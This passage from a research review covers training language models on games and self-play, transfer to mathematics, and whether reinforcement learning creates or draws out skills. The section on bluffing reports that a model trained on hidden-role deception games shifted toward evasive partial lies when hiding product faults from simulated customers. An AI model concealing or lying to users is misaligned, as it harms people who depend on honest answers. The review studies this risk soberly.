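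The throwing results give some reason to think that practice would have worked better. In thirty hours of free time, fewer than half the agents discovered how body speed affects a throw, and only three did so in the first ten hours. Yet some of the new agents got a block onto the Spire within an hour of being asked to. If they used the same trick, having a goal led them to it much faster. But a designer who doesn't know that a technique exists may never set a goal that requires it.

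The results also don't separate the effects of play from those of exploration. The notes that mattered most in the tests described how the island works, and an agent that had spent thirty hours methodically testing every object might have written better ones. The butterflies and memorials may have taught the agents nothing useful. Agent 1's discovery did start with a pointless question about how high a block could go, which fits Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz's proposal that invented goals help people think. But one example can't show that the agents needed their games to learn.

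### Skills stored in notes

An experienced agent in this study is a new agent that can read files written by earlier agents. Cloos and colleagues compared agents that had these files with agents that did not. The earlier agents also had no memory of the island except what they had read in such files. If someone deletes the files, the model keeps nothing that the agents learned about the island.

Storing skills as notes in English has advantages over training them into a network by reinforcement learning. Hiders trained by reinforcement learning in hide-and-seek had trouble using their building skills outside the game. A note is easy to inspect, and the agent can consult it whenever it seems relevant to a goal. Anyone could also copy it into another agent's files.

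But a mistake can last just as long. Early on, agent 12 measured a jump, concluded that it lifted the body by about two centimetres, and wrote this down as a fact. Later it added the advice that climbing was "a dead end". Other agents climbed by jumping throughout their runs, but agent 12 trusted its notes and never got onto a raised platform in its thirty hours or in the tests. Cloos and colleagues say on their project page that a false belief about placing blocks cut another agent's tower count about tenfold.

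The agents rarely deleted anything, and their files kept growing at a fairly steady rate. Over a much longer run, this could become a problem because a model can read only a limited amount at once.

Different agents had different false beliefs, so Cloos and colleagues suggest letting them share what they have learned. Sharing could expose errors, but it could also spread them if the agents trust one another's notes as readily as their own. Another approach is to check a skill before storing it. Voyager, an earlier agent that explores the game Minecraft, saves skills as programs that it has verified. Such a check might have caught agent 7's false belief about placing blocks, but it would have to be more than a label like the "verified" that agent 12 put on its note about jumping.

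## Whether skills learned in games carry over to other tasks

Cloos and colleagues tested their agents on a fresh copy of the island where the agents had spent thirty hours, so the results don't show whether those hours would help anywhere else. The hide-and-seek agents were tested outside their game, and most of what they had learned was of little use there. Since 2025, several groups have looked for transfer in language models by training a model on games such as poker, then testing it on mathematics problems or games it has never played.

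A model that plays poker well may have learned to work through possible cases and compare their outcomes, which would help with many problems, or it may have learned only facts that are useful in card games, such as that a king beats a queen.

### Measuring transfer between games

*Cognitive Training for Language Models* (Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "transfer value" for how much learning one game teaches a model to play another. A simple way to measure this is to compare the model's scores on the second game before and after it trains on the first. In an invented example, a model wins 20% of its draughts games before training only on chess and 32% afterwards, so chess has a transfer value of 12 percentage points for draughts. If training on draughts would have raised the figure to 60%, chess provided 30% of the benefit of direct practice. The transfer value from draughts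 to chess could be quite different, and either value could be negative.

Hongler and colleagues want to use transfer to choose a model's next training game. They propose picking the game with the highest value of

(q·d + b·p) / l

where q is how much the game improves performance on earlier games, d is how much it teaches that those games did not, b is how much it improves scores on outside tests, p is the weight given to those tests, and l is the length of the game's code. Because q and d are multiplied, a game that only repeats old lessons gets no credit from that part of the formula. The formula follows from assumptions about what a consistent rule would look like, so it still needs experiments to show that it picks useful games.

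Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Gym-V*, measured transfer directly. They trained a model that reads images on one single-player game at a time, then tested it on four. In FrozenLake, the player crosses an icy grid without falling into holes. In 2048, it slides numbered tiles together, and in Sokoban it pushes boxes onto marked squares. The fourth game was Minesweeper. The table gives the change in score, in points, from the untrained model:

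| Trained on | FrozenLake | 2048 | Minesweeper | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | +97.4 | −2.7 | +6.5 | +8.6 |
| 2048 | +25.7 | +6.0 | +3.7 | +7.0 |
| Minesweeper | +45.0 | +1.0 | +41.3 | +9.6 |
| Sokoban | +35.4 | +0.9 | +5.1 | +26.3 |

Training on a game itself always improved performance on it the most. Training on any of the other games also helped a good deal with FrozenLake, but the remaining transfer effects were all below 10 points, and one was negative. Meng and colleagues suggest that training on FrozenLake encourages cautious, local moves, which work poorly in 2048.

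Eleven of the twelve transfer values between different games are positive, so training on one game usually helped with another. However, these gains may come from learning something basic, such as how to read a board or reply with a legal move. The untrained model scored close to zero on most of the games, and the three other games all helped with Sokoban by similar amounts, although they have little in common with it or with one another.

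Meng and colleagues also trained models on six categories of one-step visual puzzle. Training on geometry made models worse at three of the other five categories, with the largest drop, 3.4 points, on combinatorial puzzles. The researchers think geometry tasks teach a model to read off an answer when it should work through several steps. They conclude that categories requiring a wide mix of skills transfer best, and they rank "cognition" (tasks such as mental rotation) first. But their measure includes each category's gain on its own held-out tasks. Without those gains, cognition drops from first to fifth, while geometry is last either way. The second ranking is somewhat unfair to cognition, because it still counts the other categories' gains on cognition tasks, which were some of their largest.

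### From poker to mathematics

The best-known positive result comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*. They trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (poker with only three cards, one for each player and one left over) and Simple Negotiation, in which players trade resources they value differently. All three games are zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

A single model played both sides, with an instruction that told it which side it was on. It wrote out its reasoning before each move and received a reward only at the end: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Some seats are better than others, since moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average result, b, for each seat in each game, and trained the model on

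A = R − b

where R is the reward. If the first player averages 0.3, for example, a win from that seat counts as 0.7 and a win from the other seat as 1.3. Without this correction, the model almost stopped writing out its reasoning within 100 to 200 updates, and its scores on other tasks fell.

After 400 updates, the researchers tested the models on eight benchmarks, or standard sets of questions. Six covered mathematics, one covered graduate-level science, and one covered a wide range of academic subjects. For comparison, they trained copies of the models to imitate 25,000 game records from a larger model. The table gives average scores in percent:

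| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Liu and colleagues report an improvement of up to 10 percentage points across four models, which they write as 10%. The fifth model, from DeepSeek, had already been trained on reasoning. The games contained no mathematics problems, so the training did not reward the improvement in mathematics, but the researchers had foreseen the possibility and were looking for it.

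The large gains were all in "base" models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in following instructions. The Llama and DeepSeek models, which had further training, gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. It is therefore unclear whether the games created new ability or drew out ability the base models already had.

The models' results in games raise the same doubt, because much of what the base model learned from the games may have been how to respond sensibly at all. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash, while a player choosing moves at random won 24.5%. After training on all three games, the model averaged 59.5% across those games and three new ones. But the standard instruction-following version of the same model averaged 57.6% without this training.

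Liu and colleagues looked for reasoning habits that could explain the gains in mathematics. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, label 290 game records and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model they studied worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. Both the habits and the mathematics scores had increased during training, which fits the idea that the model carried the habits over. The similar rates of working through cases add little evidence, though, because the method is common in mathematics, and a model could use it equally often in both activities without having carried it over from one to the other.

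### Which game taught which skill

Liu and colleagues had chosen tic-tac-toe to train spatial reasoning, poker to train reasoning about probability, and negotiation to train strategy. To find out whether the games did this, they trained a specialist model on each one and tested all three on new games that seemed to need similar skills. Snake involves moving around a grid, Pig Dice is about when to stop rolling a die, and Truth and Deception is about misleading an opponent. In each cell below, the first figure is the specialist's win rate against the other two specialists and the second is its win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash:

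| Trained on | Snake | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 56.0% / 28.1% | 56.7% / 97.6% | 48.7% / 79.9% |
| Kuhn poker | 42.5% / 27.7% | 91.7% / 98.8% | 45.4% / 81.6% |
| Simple Negotiation | 41.0% / 26.4% | 1.1% / 98.6% | 55.8% / 82.8% |

When the specialists played one another, each did best at the game that resembled its training. Against Gemini, they did almost equally well in every game. Pig Dice was too easy to separate them, since all three won nearly every time, but that doesn't explain the similar results in Snake. Each specialist may have learned a little that was specific to its own training game and more that any of the games could have taught.

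The benchmark results show the same pattern. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 43.4% after training on poker alone and 44.5% after training on all three games, so poker alone produced about nine-tenths of the gain.

### Games compared with mathematics and code

Even if games help with reasoning, training on ordinary problems might help more. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) compared the two by training copies of one model on 100 game tasks, 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems. They then gave each copy the same 3,100 puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection that includes algebra, graphs and logic.

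On Reasoning Gym, the model trained on games got 63.5% right, compared with 62.3% for the model trained on mathematics, 59.0% for the one trained on code and 56.0% for the original model. The lead over mathematics is small but probably real (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.0 points). However, the mathematics model had only 100 problems to train on, and a model eventually stops learning from repeated problems, while a game can start from a new position each time. Reasoning Gym also contains games and grid puzzles, which favour a model trained on games. The effects of game training on separate tests of competition mathematics and software engineering were inconclusive.

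### Puzzles with hidden rules

Most of these games come with written rules, and a model may already have read about tic-tac-toe and poker. In *Witness*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) built puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. The player draws a path across a grid and submits it. If the path breaks a hidden rule, the game rejects it and highlights the squares where it went wrong, so the player can guess the rule and try another path. This single-player game is closer to exploration, which biologists distinguish from play, than to a contest.

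The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B on 22 of these games and tested it on 17 others with rules that did not appear in training. Each model played every test game five times, and each game had 20 levels, for a total of 1,700 level attempts per model. The trained model solved 122, up from 67 before training. Its score on the early levels, where 100 roughly means solving them as efficiently as people do, rose from 2.1 to 5.4.

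The model learned something that applied to new rules, but it remained very poor at the puzzles. Anthropic's Fable-5, the best of the 18 models that Ning and colleagues tested, solved 24% of the levels under somewhat different settings. The smaller model also struggled when it didn't have to discover the rules. Before it had any puzzle training, being told the rules raised its score on another set of games only from 8.0 to 10.1. The same help raised the score of Anthropic's Opus-5 from 59.9 to 97.8.

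Tests outside the puzzles gave stronger evidence of transfer. On four outside benchmarks of rule discovery and hypothesis testing, the trained model improved by an average of 4.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 6.2). The clearest gains were in deciphering invented codes (4.8 points) and choosing experiments that rule out wrong hypotheses (2.3 points). The evidence for a gain in discovering physical laws was borderline. The largest gain, 6.1 points on a measure of whether the model tries to disprove its own ideas, was too uncertain to be strong evidence by itself.

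A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, did not improve even on the training games, so it had no gains to transfer. Ning and colleagues' result therefore concerns one model. But the tests closely resemble the puzzles, since both require guessing a rule, testing the guess and revising it, so transfer is easier to believe here than between poker and geometry.

### New games and new opponents

A model can learn the habits of one opponent instead of learning to play well. To check for this, He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, tested with new games and a new opponent. They used team games in which some players hide who they are. In Werewolves, for example, villagers discuss whom to vote out, while two werewolves secretly among them kill a player each night.

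Qwen3-4B first learned to imitate moves from games that stronger models had won. It then trained by reinforcement learning on three games, with a reward that depended mainly on winning or losing. The model controlled one player, frozen copies of its earlier self played its teammates, and a stronger Google model, Gemma-3-27B, ran the other team. The table gives the percentage of games it won:

| Test | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
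|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training games, against Gemma | 33.3 | 56.7 | 81.1 | 85.6 |
| Three new games, against Gemma | 38.6 | 39.7 | 54.4 | 44.7 |

Imitation did almost nothing to improve the model's play in new games. Reinforcement learning improved it considerably, but much of that gain later disappeared. Between updates 180 and 240, the model kept getting better at the games it was practising and got worse at the others. In a new game called Resistance, spies win by secretly sabotaging missions. The model had won 52 of 60 games as the spies, but later won only 27 because it often failed to sabotage. In another new game, the model was supposed to guess a secret word but said that it needed to eat some cheese.

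The 54.4% is also inflated, because He and colleagues picked the main version of the model by its results on those same new games. When they repeated the training, the second model won 51.4% of the new games after 60 updates but only 38.1% after 180, slightly below the 39.7% from before reinforcement learning. Ten runs with less data per update averaged 45.8% at the end. All ten finished above 39.7%, so some transfer seems real, but about 6 percentage points is a fairer estimate of its size than 15.

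Against Qwen3.8-27B, a new opponent that had taken no part in training, the model's win rate on new games rose from 31.9% to 37.5%, which is barely statistically significant. Across all six games, when the model played on the side looking for hidden players, its win rate rose from 40.8% to 57.2%, about as much as it had against Gemma. When it played on the hidden side, its win rate stayed at 37.5%, although against Gemma it had risen from 51.9% to 74.4%. Apparently the model had learned to cooperate in a way that worked against both opponents, but its new skill at deception worked only on Gemma.

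The skills did not carry over far beyond this type of game either. In a tournament of 17 social games, the models improved mostly in games with hidden roles. Two of the three trained model sizes also improved at bargaining, but none changed significantly in games of bluffing or social strategy.

### Does bluffing spread outside the game?

A model that learns to win games by misleading others could carry the habit into ordinary conversation, where its designers would not have rewarded it and would not want it. Poker and negotiation pose some of the same risk as the game Werewolf, because they also reward players for hiding what they know.

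He and colleagues tested for this directly with AI-LieDar, a set of simulated conversations in which an AI assistant has a reason to hide bad news. For instance, a customer may ask about a product that has a faulty zip. Another language model played the person and judged the answers. Across 290 conversations, the shares were:

| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright lie |
|---|---|---|---|
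| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 updates | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 updates | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

During reinforcement learning, outright lies became less common, while partial lies, in which the model conceals the problem or is evasive about it, became more common. The share of truthful answers did not change significantly, so the games may have changed how the model deceives without making it less truthful overall.

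The change matches what the model learned in the games. When it played on the hidden side, it told fewer factual lies that other players could check and more often accused players it knew to be innocent. Such accusations are hard to disprove, and they rose from 22% of speeches after imitation to 40% after 240 updates. Concealment is similarly hard to disprove in conversation, and an evasive answer may be worse for a customer than a clumsy lie because it is harder to notice.

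The games may not be the cause, however. He and colleagues did not compare this model with one trained for as long on games without deception, and any long training on winning might make a model more guarded. The model also became more truthful after the imitation stage, when it copied GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma, but it may have picked up their general manner along with their moves. The conversations gave the assistant a motive to mislead, so they cannot show whether a model would begin deceiving people without one. The test also covered only one small model, which told the whole truth less than a sixth of the time before it had played any games.

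### Variety of games

Training on many games rewards a model more for learning what they have in common. Stooke and colleagues saw large benefits from varied training in simulated worlds, but a language model that plays more kinds of game often also plays more games in total. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, separated the variety of games from the total number played.

The researchers used language models to invent games, because people write new ones slowly. One model wrote the rules of a game and another turned them into code. A third wrote its own code from the same rules, and the researchers rejected the game if the two programs ever gave different results. This produced 26 new games. With the three from Liu and colleagues and variations such as larger boards, the collection came to 336 versions.

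A larger model, Qwen3-32B, played these games against itself, and smaller models learned by copying its play. The researchers kept the number of game records the same and varied only the number of kinds of game in them. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 59.1% on 13 benchmarks after training on 4 kinds of game and 63.5% after training on 23, with the biggest gain between 4 and 8. When the researchers used all the kinds of game and added more records, scores stopped rising after about 1,000 records. This is good evidence that variety itself helps, at least for a model that learns by imitation.

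Self-play contributed much less than copying the larger model's play. Copying raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 45.5% to 62.5%, nearly nine-tenths of the total gain, and self-play then raised it to 64.9%. Across four models, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. It also needed a new way to estimate each game's expected result, since a model meets most versions only a few times during training. With the running averages that Liu and colleagues used, two of the four models got slightly worse.

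Games did not always help more than ordinary reasoning problems. On Mistral-Nemo, the generated games raised the average from 43.1% to 47.9%, but reasoning problems from the same larger model raised it to 53.7%. The original three games lowered it slightly. On the other three models, the generated games beat the reasoning problems by 1.7 to 3.3 points.

The content of the extra games also seems to matter. For Qwen3-4B-Base, their advantage over the original three was mostly in mathematics, at 6.1 points. Many of the new betting and negotiation games require arithmetic to work out the score, so the larger model's play included calculations for the smaller one to copy. A varied collection may help partly because it is more likely to include something similar to the test.

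### Changing opponents

An opponent that never changes has fixed weaknesses, and a model can win by exploiting them. Liu and colleagues trained models against fixed opponents as well as through self-play. Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random. When the opponent was Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, the model's win rate rose from zero to 62.5%, but its benchmark gains were smaller than with self-play. In self-play, the model won only 51% to 52% of games against recent versions of itself, because its opponent kept improving too. Bansal and colleagues' wrestlers also did better when their opponents came from many stages of training.

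He et al. found the opposite. Their self-play model won 42.8% of the new games after 40 updates, then broke down around update 90, when its answers ran on until they hit the length limit. Training one player against the fixed Gemma model was more stable and reached higher scores.

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. He and colleagues' ten lighter runs against Gemma averaged 43.0% on the new games after 60 updates, so self-play was doing about as well before it broke down. Liu and colleagues' models also broke down until they corrected for the difference between seats. Self-play may be harder to keep stable, especially with five or six players. Gemma was also much stronger than the model at first, and a model can keep learning from a strong fixed opponent for longer than from a weak one. Training against a fixed opponent had a drawback on the hidden side, where the skill failed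 completely against a different model.

### What the training rewards

A reward for winning makes no distinction between good reasoning and a lucky trick. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, argue that plain self-play therefore teaches many tricks that work in only one game. They kept the three games from Liu and colleagues but had GPT-4 read the model's reasoning and give it two marks. One, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the reasoning relies on general ideas such as expected value. The other, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning builds on itself from turn to turn. The quantity that drives training becomes

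A × φ + 0.2 × ψ

where A is the result compared with expectation, as before. Suppose a win is worth 0.6. If the model reasoned in general terms and developed its ideas well, the win counts as 0.8. If it relied on a trick and its reasoning neither improved nor got worse, the win counts as nothing.

Multiplying by φ also affects losses: a loss worth −1.4 counts in full if the reasoning was general, and not at all if it was a trick. The model therefore learns mostly from games in which it reasoned generally, whether it won or lost. Only ψ adds a direct bonus for how the model reasons.

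With Qwen3-4B-Base, this method beat a new run of Liu and colleagues' method on eight of nine benchmarks. The largest gains are less impressive when counted in problems solved. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition doubled from 10% to 20%, which means it solved six of the 30 problems instead of three.

The fresh run was also weaker than the original, scoring 45% on one set of competition problems where Liu and colleagues had reported 61.6%. On the eight benchmarks that both groups used, Feng and colleagues' model averaged 43.3%, slightly below the 44.5% Liu and colleagues reported for plain self-play. This comparison is rough because the groups tested their models differently, but it makes the new reward's advantage uncertain.

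Ning and colleagues tried a related idea in their hidden-rule puzzles. They gave extra credit to attempts in which the model proposed a rule that it kept until the end of a successful game. This worked no better than giving every step of the game equal credit. They suspect that the extra credit often went to wrong ideas, because a model can solve a puzzle even when its rule is false.

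## Whether training creates new skills or draws out old ones

A language model that gets better at mathematics after playing poker may have learned something new from the games, or it may just be making more use of something it had already learned from text in its original training (pretraining). Researchers use "elicitation" to mean drawing out an ability that a model already has, through prompting, tools or light further training. New learning and elicitation both raise a model's score, so comparing scores before and after training cannot distinguish them.

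### The pass@k test

The usual test is to give the untrained model many tries. Language models choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If the untrained model solves a problem even once, and not by luck, the ability was already present and training only made it more reliable.

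For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each try,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% chance of success per try has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, because the probability that it fails every time is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If training raises the chance per try to 60%, the model succeeds thirty times as often with one try but only slightly more often with 100. A gain that shrinks like this as the number of tries grows suggests that training drew out a skill the model already had.

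The test can produce both false positives and false negatives. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Repeated failure isn't conclusive either, because a model with a 2% chance of success per try has about an 8% chance of failing 128 times in a row.

### Base models catch up

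Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to models that had learned from a simple reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The trained models did better with one try. With tens or hundreds of tries, the base models caught up and usually overtook them, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The table follows one model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it trained on competition mathematics, and gives the percentage of problems solved:

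| Training updates | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. A trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

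Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it got right, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program would rarely pass a full set of tests by luck.

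The training method helps to explain the pattern. A common algorithm has the model answer each problem several times and compares each reward with the group's average:

A = (r − average) / standard deviation

If one answer in eight is correct, it gets a value of about 2.6 and the others get about −0.4, so the model shifts towards the successful answer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if all eight fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 2% chance of success per try has about a 15% chance of at least one success in eight tries. If its chance per try is 1 in 10,000, that falls below 0.1%. The model is therefore least likely to learn from problems that require a new skill.

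One reply was that researchers had stopped training too soon. NVIDIA's ProRL, a method for much longer training, seemed to take models beyond what their base models could do. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked on ProRL, tested this claim one question at a time, with up to 16,384 tries on some tasks. One ProRL model solved 48 questions that its base model never did, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Losses outnumbered gains for all eight trained models in their main comparison. In a puzzle about counting legs, training raised success on the first try from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 tries the base model reached 40% and the trained one 30%.

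Some of those losses may not be real. Wu and colleagues also found that training made the models' final answers much less varied. A model with more varied answers will get more problems right by luck when a benchmark checks only the final answer, as many of these do. But this doesn't explain the similar results in programming, and the 48 gains are also hard to dismiss. Longer training seems to add some ability, though less than the improvement in first-try results suggests.

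A later study, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. The untrained model could also solve all of them when allowed up to 64 tries at each. Short training mainly taught the model to format its answers properly, and longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

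### Training that goes further

The best evidence for a new skill comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted Manufactoria, a puzzle game about building factories that sort robots, into a programming language they invented. Qwen3-4B could solve none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 tries at each. After training, it solved all of them.

Ordinary training with a pass-or-fail reward achieved nothing, because there were no successes to reinforce. Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. The model still produced complete solutions less than 0.01% of the time, but this gave it a starting point. They then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 updates, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

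The untrained model may have failed partly because the language was unfamiliar, and it presumably knew something about similar kinds of program. Still, it could not do the task before training and could afterwards, which shows that reinforcement learning is not limited to abilities that repeated sampling can find. However, the skill was intended, since the researchers chose it, rewarded it and designed the training to lead to it. In separate tests with simulated bouncing balls, trained models handled harder and recombined problems but did badly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

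Cai and colleagues dealt with universal failure in another way. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 tries, showed it a few worked solutions from a teacher, and then continued reinforcement learning. The share of problems that models solved within 256 tries rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that training can expand what a model can do, but some of the new ability may have come from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model can exceed its base model's abilities by imitating a stronger model.

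A skill can also be new because it combines old ones. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to reach a target number by doing arithmetic with a given set of numbers. The models then solved problems with more numbers, using arrangements of operations that had not appeared in training. *Composition-RL* (2026) linked mathematics problems so that the answer to one was needed for the next. A model trained on linked pairs solved 69% of linked triples, compared with 40% for one trained on ordinary problems.

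Practising the parts separately seems to work less well. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models which had mastered two mathematical skills usually could not combine them, and that scores on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero after training. In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers first taught models to reason forwards, backwards or both ways. Reinforcement learning then improved performance only on the kinds of problem that suited a strategy the model already had. These results suggest that a game could produce a new combination of skills if winning requires it, but is much less likely to teach a skill the model lacks.

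### A strategy that disappears on harder problems

Pang and Wang found in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) that a model can learn a good strategy and then stop using it. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function and an output, and asked for two different strings of digits that would each produce that output. The model could work backwards through the code ("derivation") or try whole strings one after another ("enumeration").

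The difference between enumeration and derivation matters more as problems grow. There are a million strings of six digits, and enumeration rules them out one at a time, while deriving a single digit from the code rules out 900,000 at once. Finding one of S solutions among N candidates takes log₂(N/S) bits of information, or about 19 bits if two of the million strings work. Deriving one digit supplies about 3.3 of those bits.

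After training, the model solved about 90% of problems like those it had practised and used derivation in 85% of its answers. On three harder sets of problems, it used derivation less than half the time. Accuracy fell to 6% on functions whose output differed in length from the input. In many failures, the model kept enumerating until it reached the length limit.

Pang and Wang then replaced half of the training problems with single-solution problems. The harder tests mostly required several solutions, so the new problems resembled them less. Even so, the model's use of derivation on those tests almost doubled, and its accuracy rose substantially. Single-solution problems apparently reward derivation more clearly. When they made up three-quarters of the training, the model used derivation even more but was less accurate, partly because it had less practice at finding several solutions.

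Pang and Wang say their study complements both sides of the dispute, and it does make it harder to choose between them. The first model had learned derivation but failed to use it on the harder problems, where it was most needed. Its low score on those problems mostly reflected a poor choice of strategy, though the score alone would have suggested that it had never learned the skill. The study also gives some reason to vary a game even when the variations look less like the eventual task.

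### Rewards decided at random

A reward unrelated to whether answers are right should not teach a model new skills. In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), training with such rewards still raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct ones by 29.1. Rewards that didn't favor correct answers often failed to help models from other families, such as Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo.

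Researchers disagree about the reason. According to *Spurious Rewards*, the training algorithm has a bias that strengthens whatever a model already tends to do. Qwen's mathematics models often reason in Python code, without running it, and they do better when they do. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that meaningless rewards raised the share of answers reasoned in code from about 65% to over 90%.

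Another explanation is that the model had seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a test free of this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation and attributes the effect to changes in how varied the model's answers are. According to the review, the question is still open.

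The effect may not be limited to Qwen. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers gave an OLMo model strings of random text and random rewards. The outcome depended strongly on whether the text came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. The researchers propose using random rewards to find out how much ability further training can bring out without any information about which answers are correct.

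A study of game training therefore needs a control copy of the model that plays the same games for as long, with a coin toss deciding which side gets the winner's reward. If that copy improves as much at mathematics, learning to win was not the cause. The study should also cover several families of models, use tests written after the models were trained, and compare results on a single try and over many tries. These precautions matter for the poker results because Qwen base models had the largest gains.

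Another useful comparison is between training and better instructions. He and colleagues trained a Qwen model on games with hidden roles, and also gave the untrained model a strategy guide for each game. On the games used in training, the guide raised the untrained model's win rate from 33.3% to 41.7%, while training raised it to 81.1%. On new games, which the trained model had never played, the guide raised the win rate only from 38.6% to 42.8%, a difference that could be chance, while the main trained model reached 54.4%. The guide therefore produced about a quarter of the gain from training, even though it covered the new games. Good advice alone does not seem to explain what training added, although ten runs with a lighter version of the training averaged 45.8% on the new games, only 3 points above the guide.

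### A model that sets its own problems

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model learns by inventing problems and solving them. It has to predict a short program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. Python runs the programs and checks the answers, so nobody has to supply problems or solutions.

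The same model sets and solves the problems, with a separate reward for each task. For setting a problem, it receives nothing if its attempts to solve it all succeed or all fail. Otherwise it receives 1 minus the share that succeed, so a problem solved once in eight tries earns 0.875 and one solved seven times in eight earns 0.125. This favours problems the model can solve but usually doesn't, and the problems change as it improves. It starts with only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

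Zhao and colleagues tested the models on programming and mathematics problems written by people. The table gives average scores in percent:

| Starting model | Mathematics before | Mathematics after | Programming before | Programming after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.5 | 38.4 | 52.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 18.8 | 26.5 | 51.2 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 23.9 | 39.1 | 56.6 | 61.6 |
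| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 20.2 | 43.0 | 60.0 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 6.8 | 28.5 | 31.6 |

The gains in mathematics are striking because the training rewarded only answers to programming puzzles. Other models trained on programming problems written by people improved at mathematics by an average of only 0.65 points.

The models trained only on problems they set themselves, but pretraining had already taught them to write working programs and exposed them to mathematics. Larger Qwen models gained more than smaller ones, and Llama gained little. After training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.4% in mathematics, close to the 37.0% scored by the standard instruction-following version of the same model. These results are consistent with training drawing out existing skills, though a stronger model may also be better at learning new ones.

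Learning to set better problems made only a modest difference. The full method raised Qwen2.5-7B's combined average from 39.8% to 46.8%. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only to solve problems, the average still rose to 45.4%, so about four-fifths of the gain didn't depend on rewarding the model for its choice of problems.

The main results come from a single try per question, with each model always choosing its most likely next word, so they cannot show whether the base models would have caught up with more tries. Several of the researchers also worked on the study by Yue and colleagues, which found that base models usually do catch up. A comparison over many tries, with random rewards as a control, would show how much of the improvement came from new abilities. For now, the results are good evidence that a model can improve by setting its own problems, but only weakly suggest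 that it gains abilities it never had.

### Agents that start from nothing

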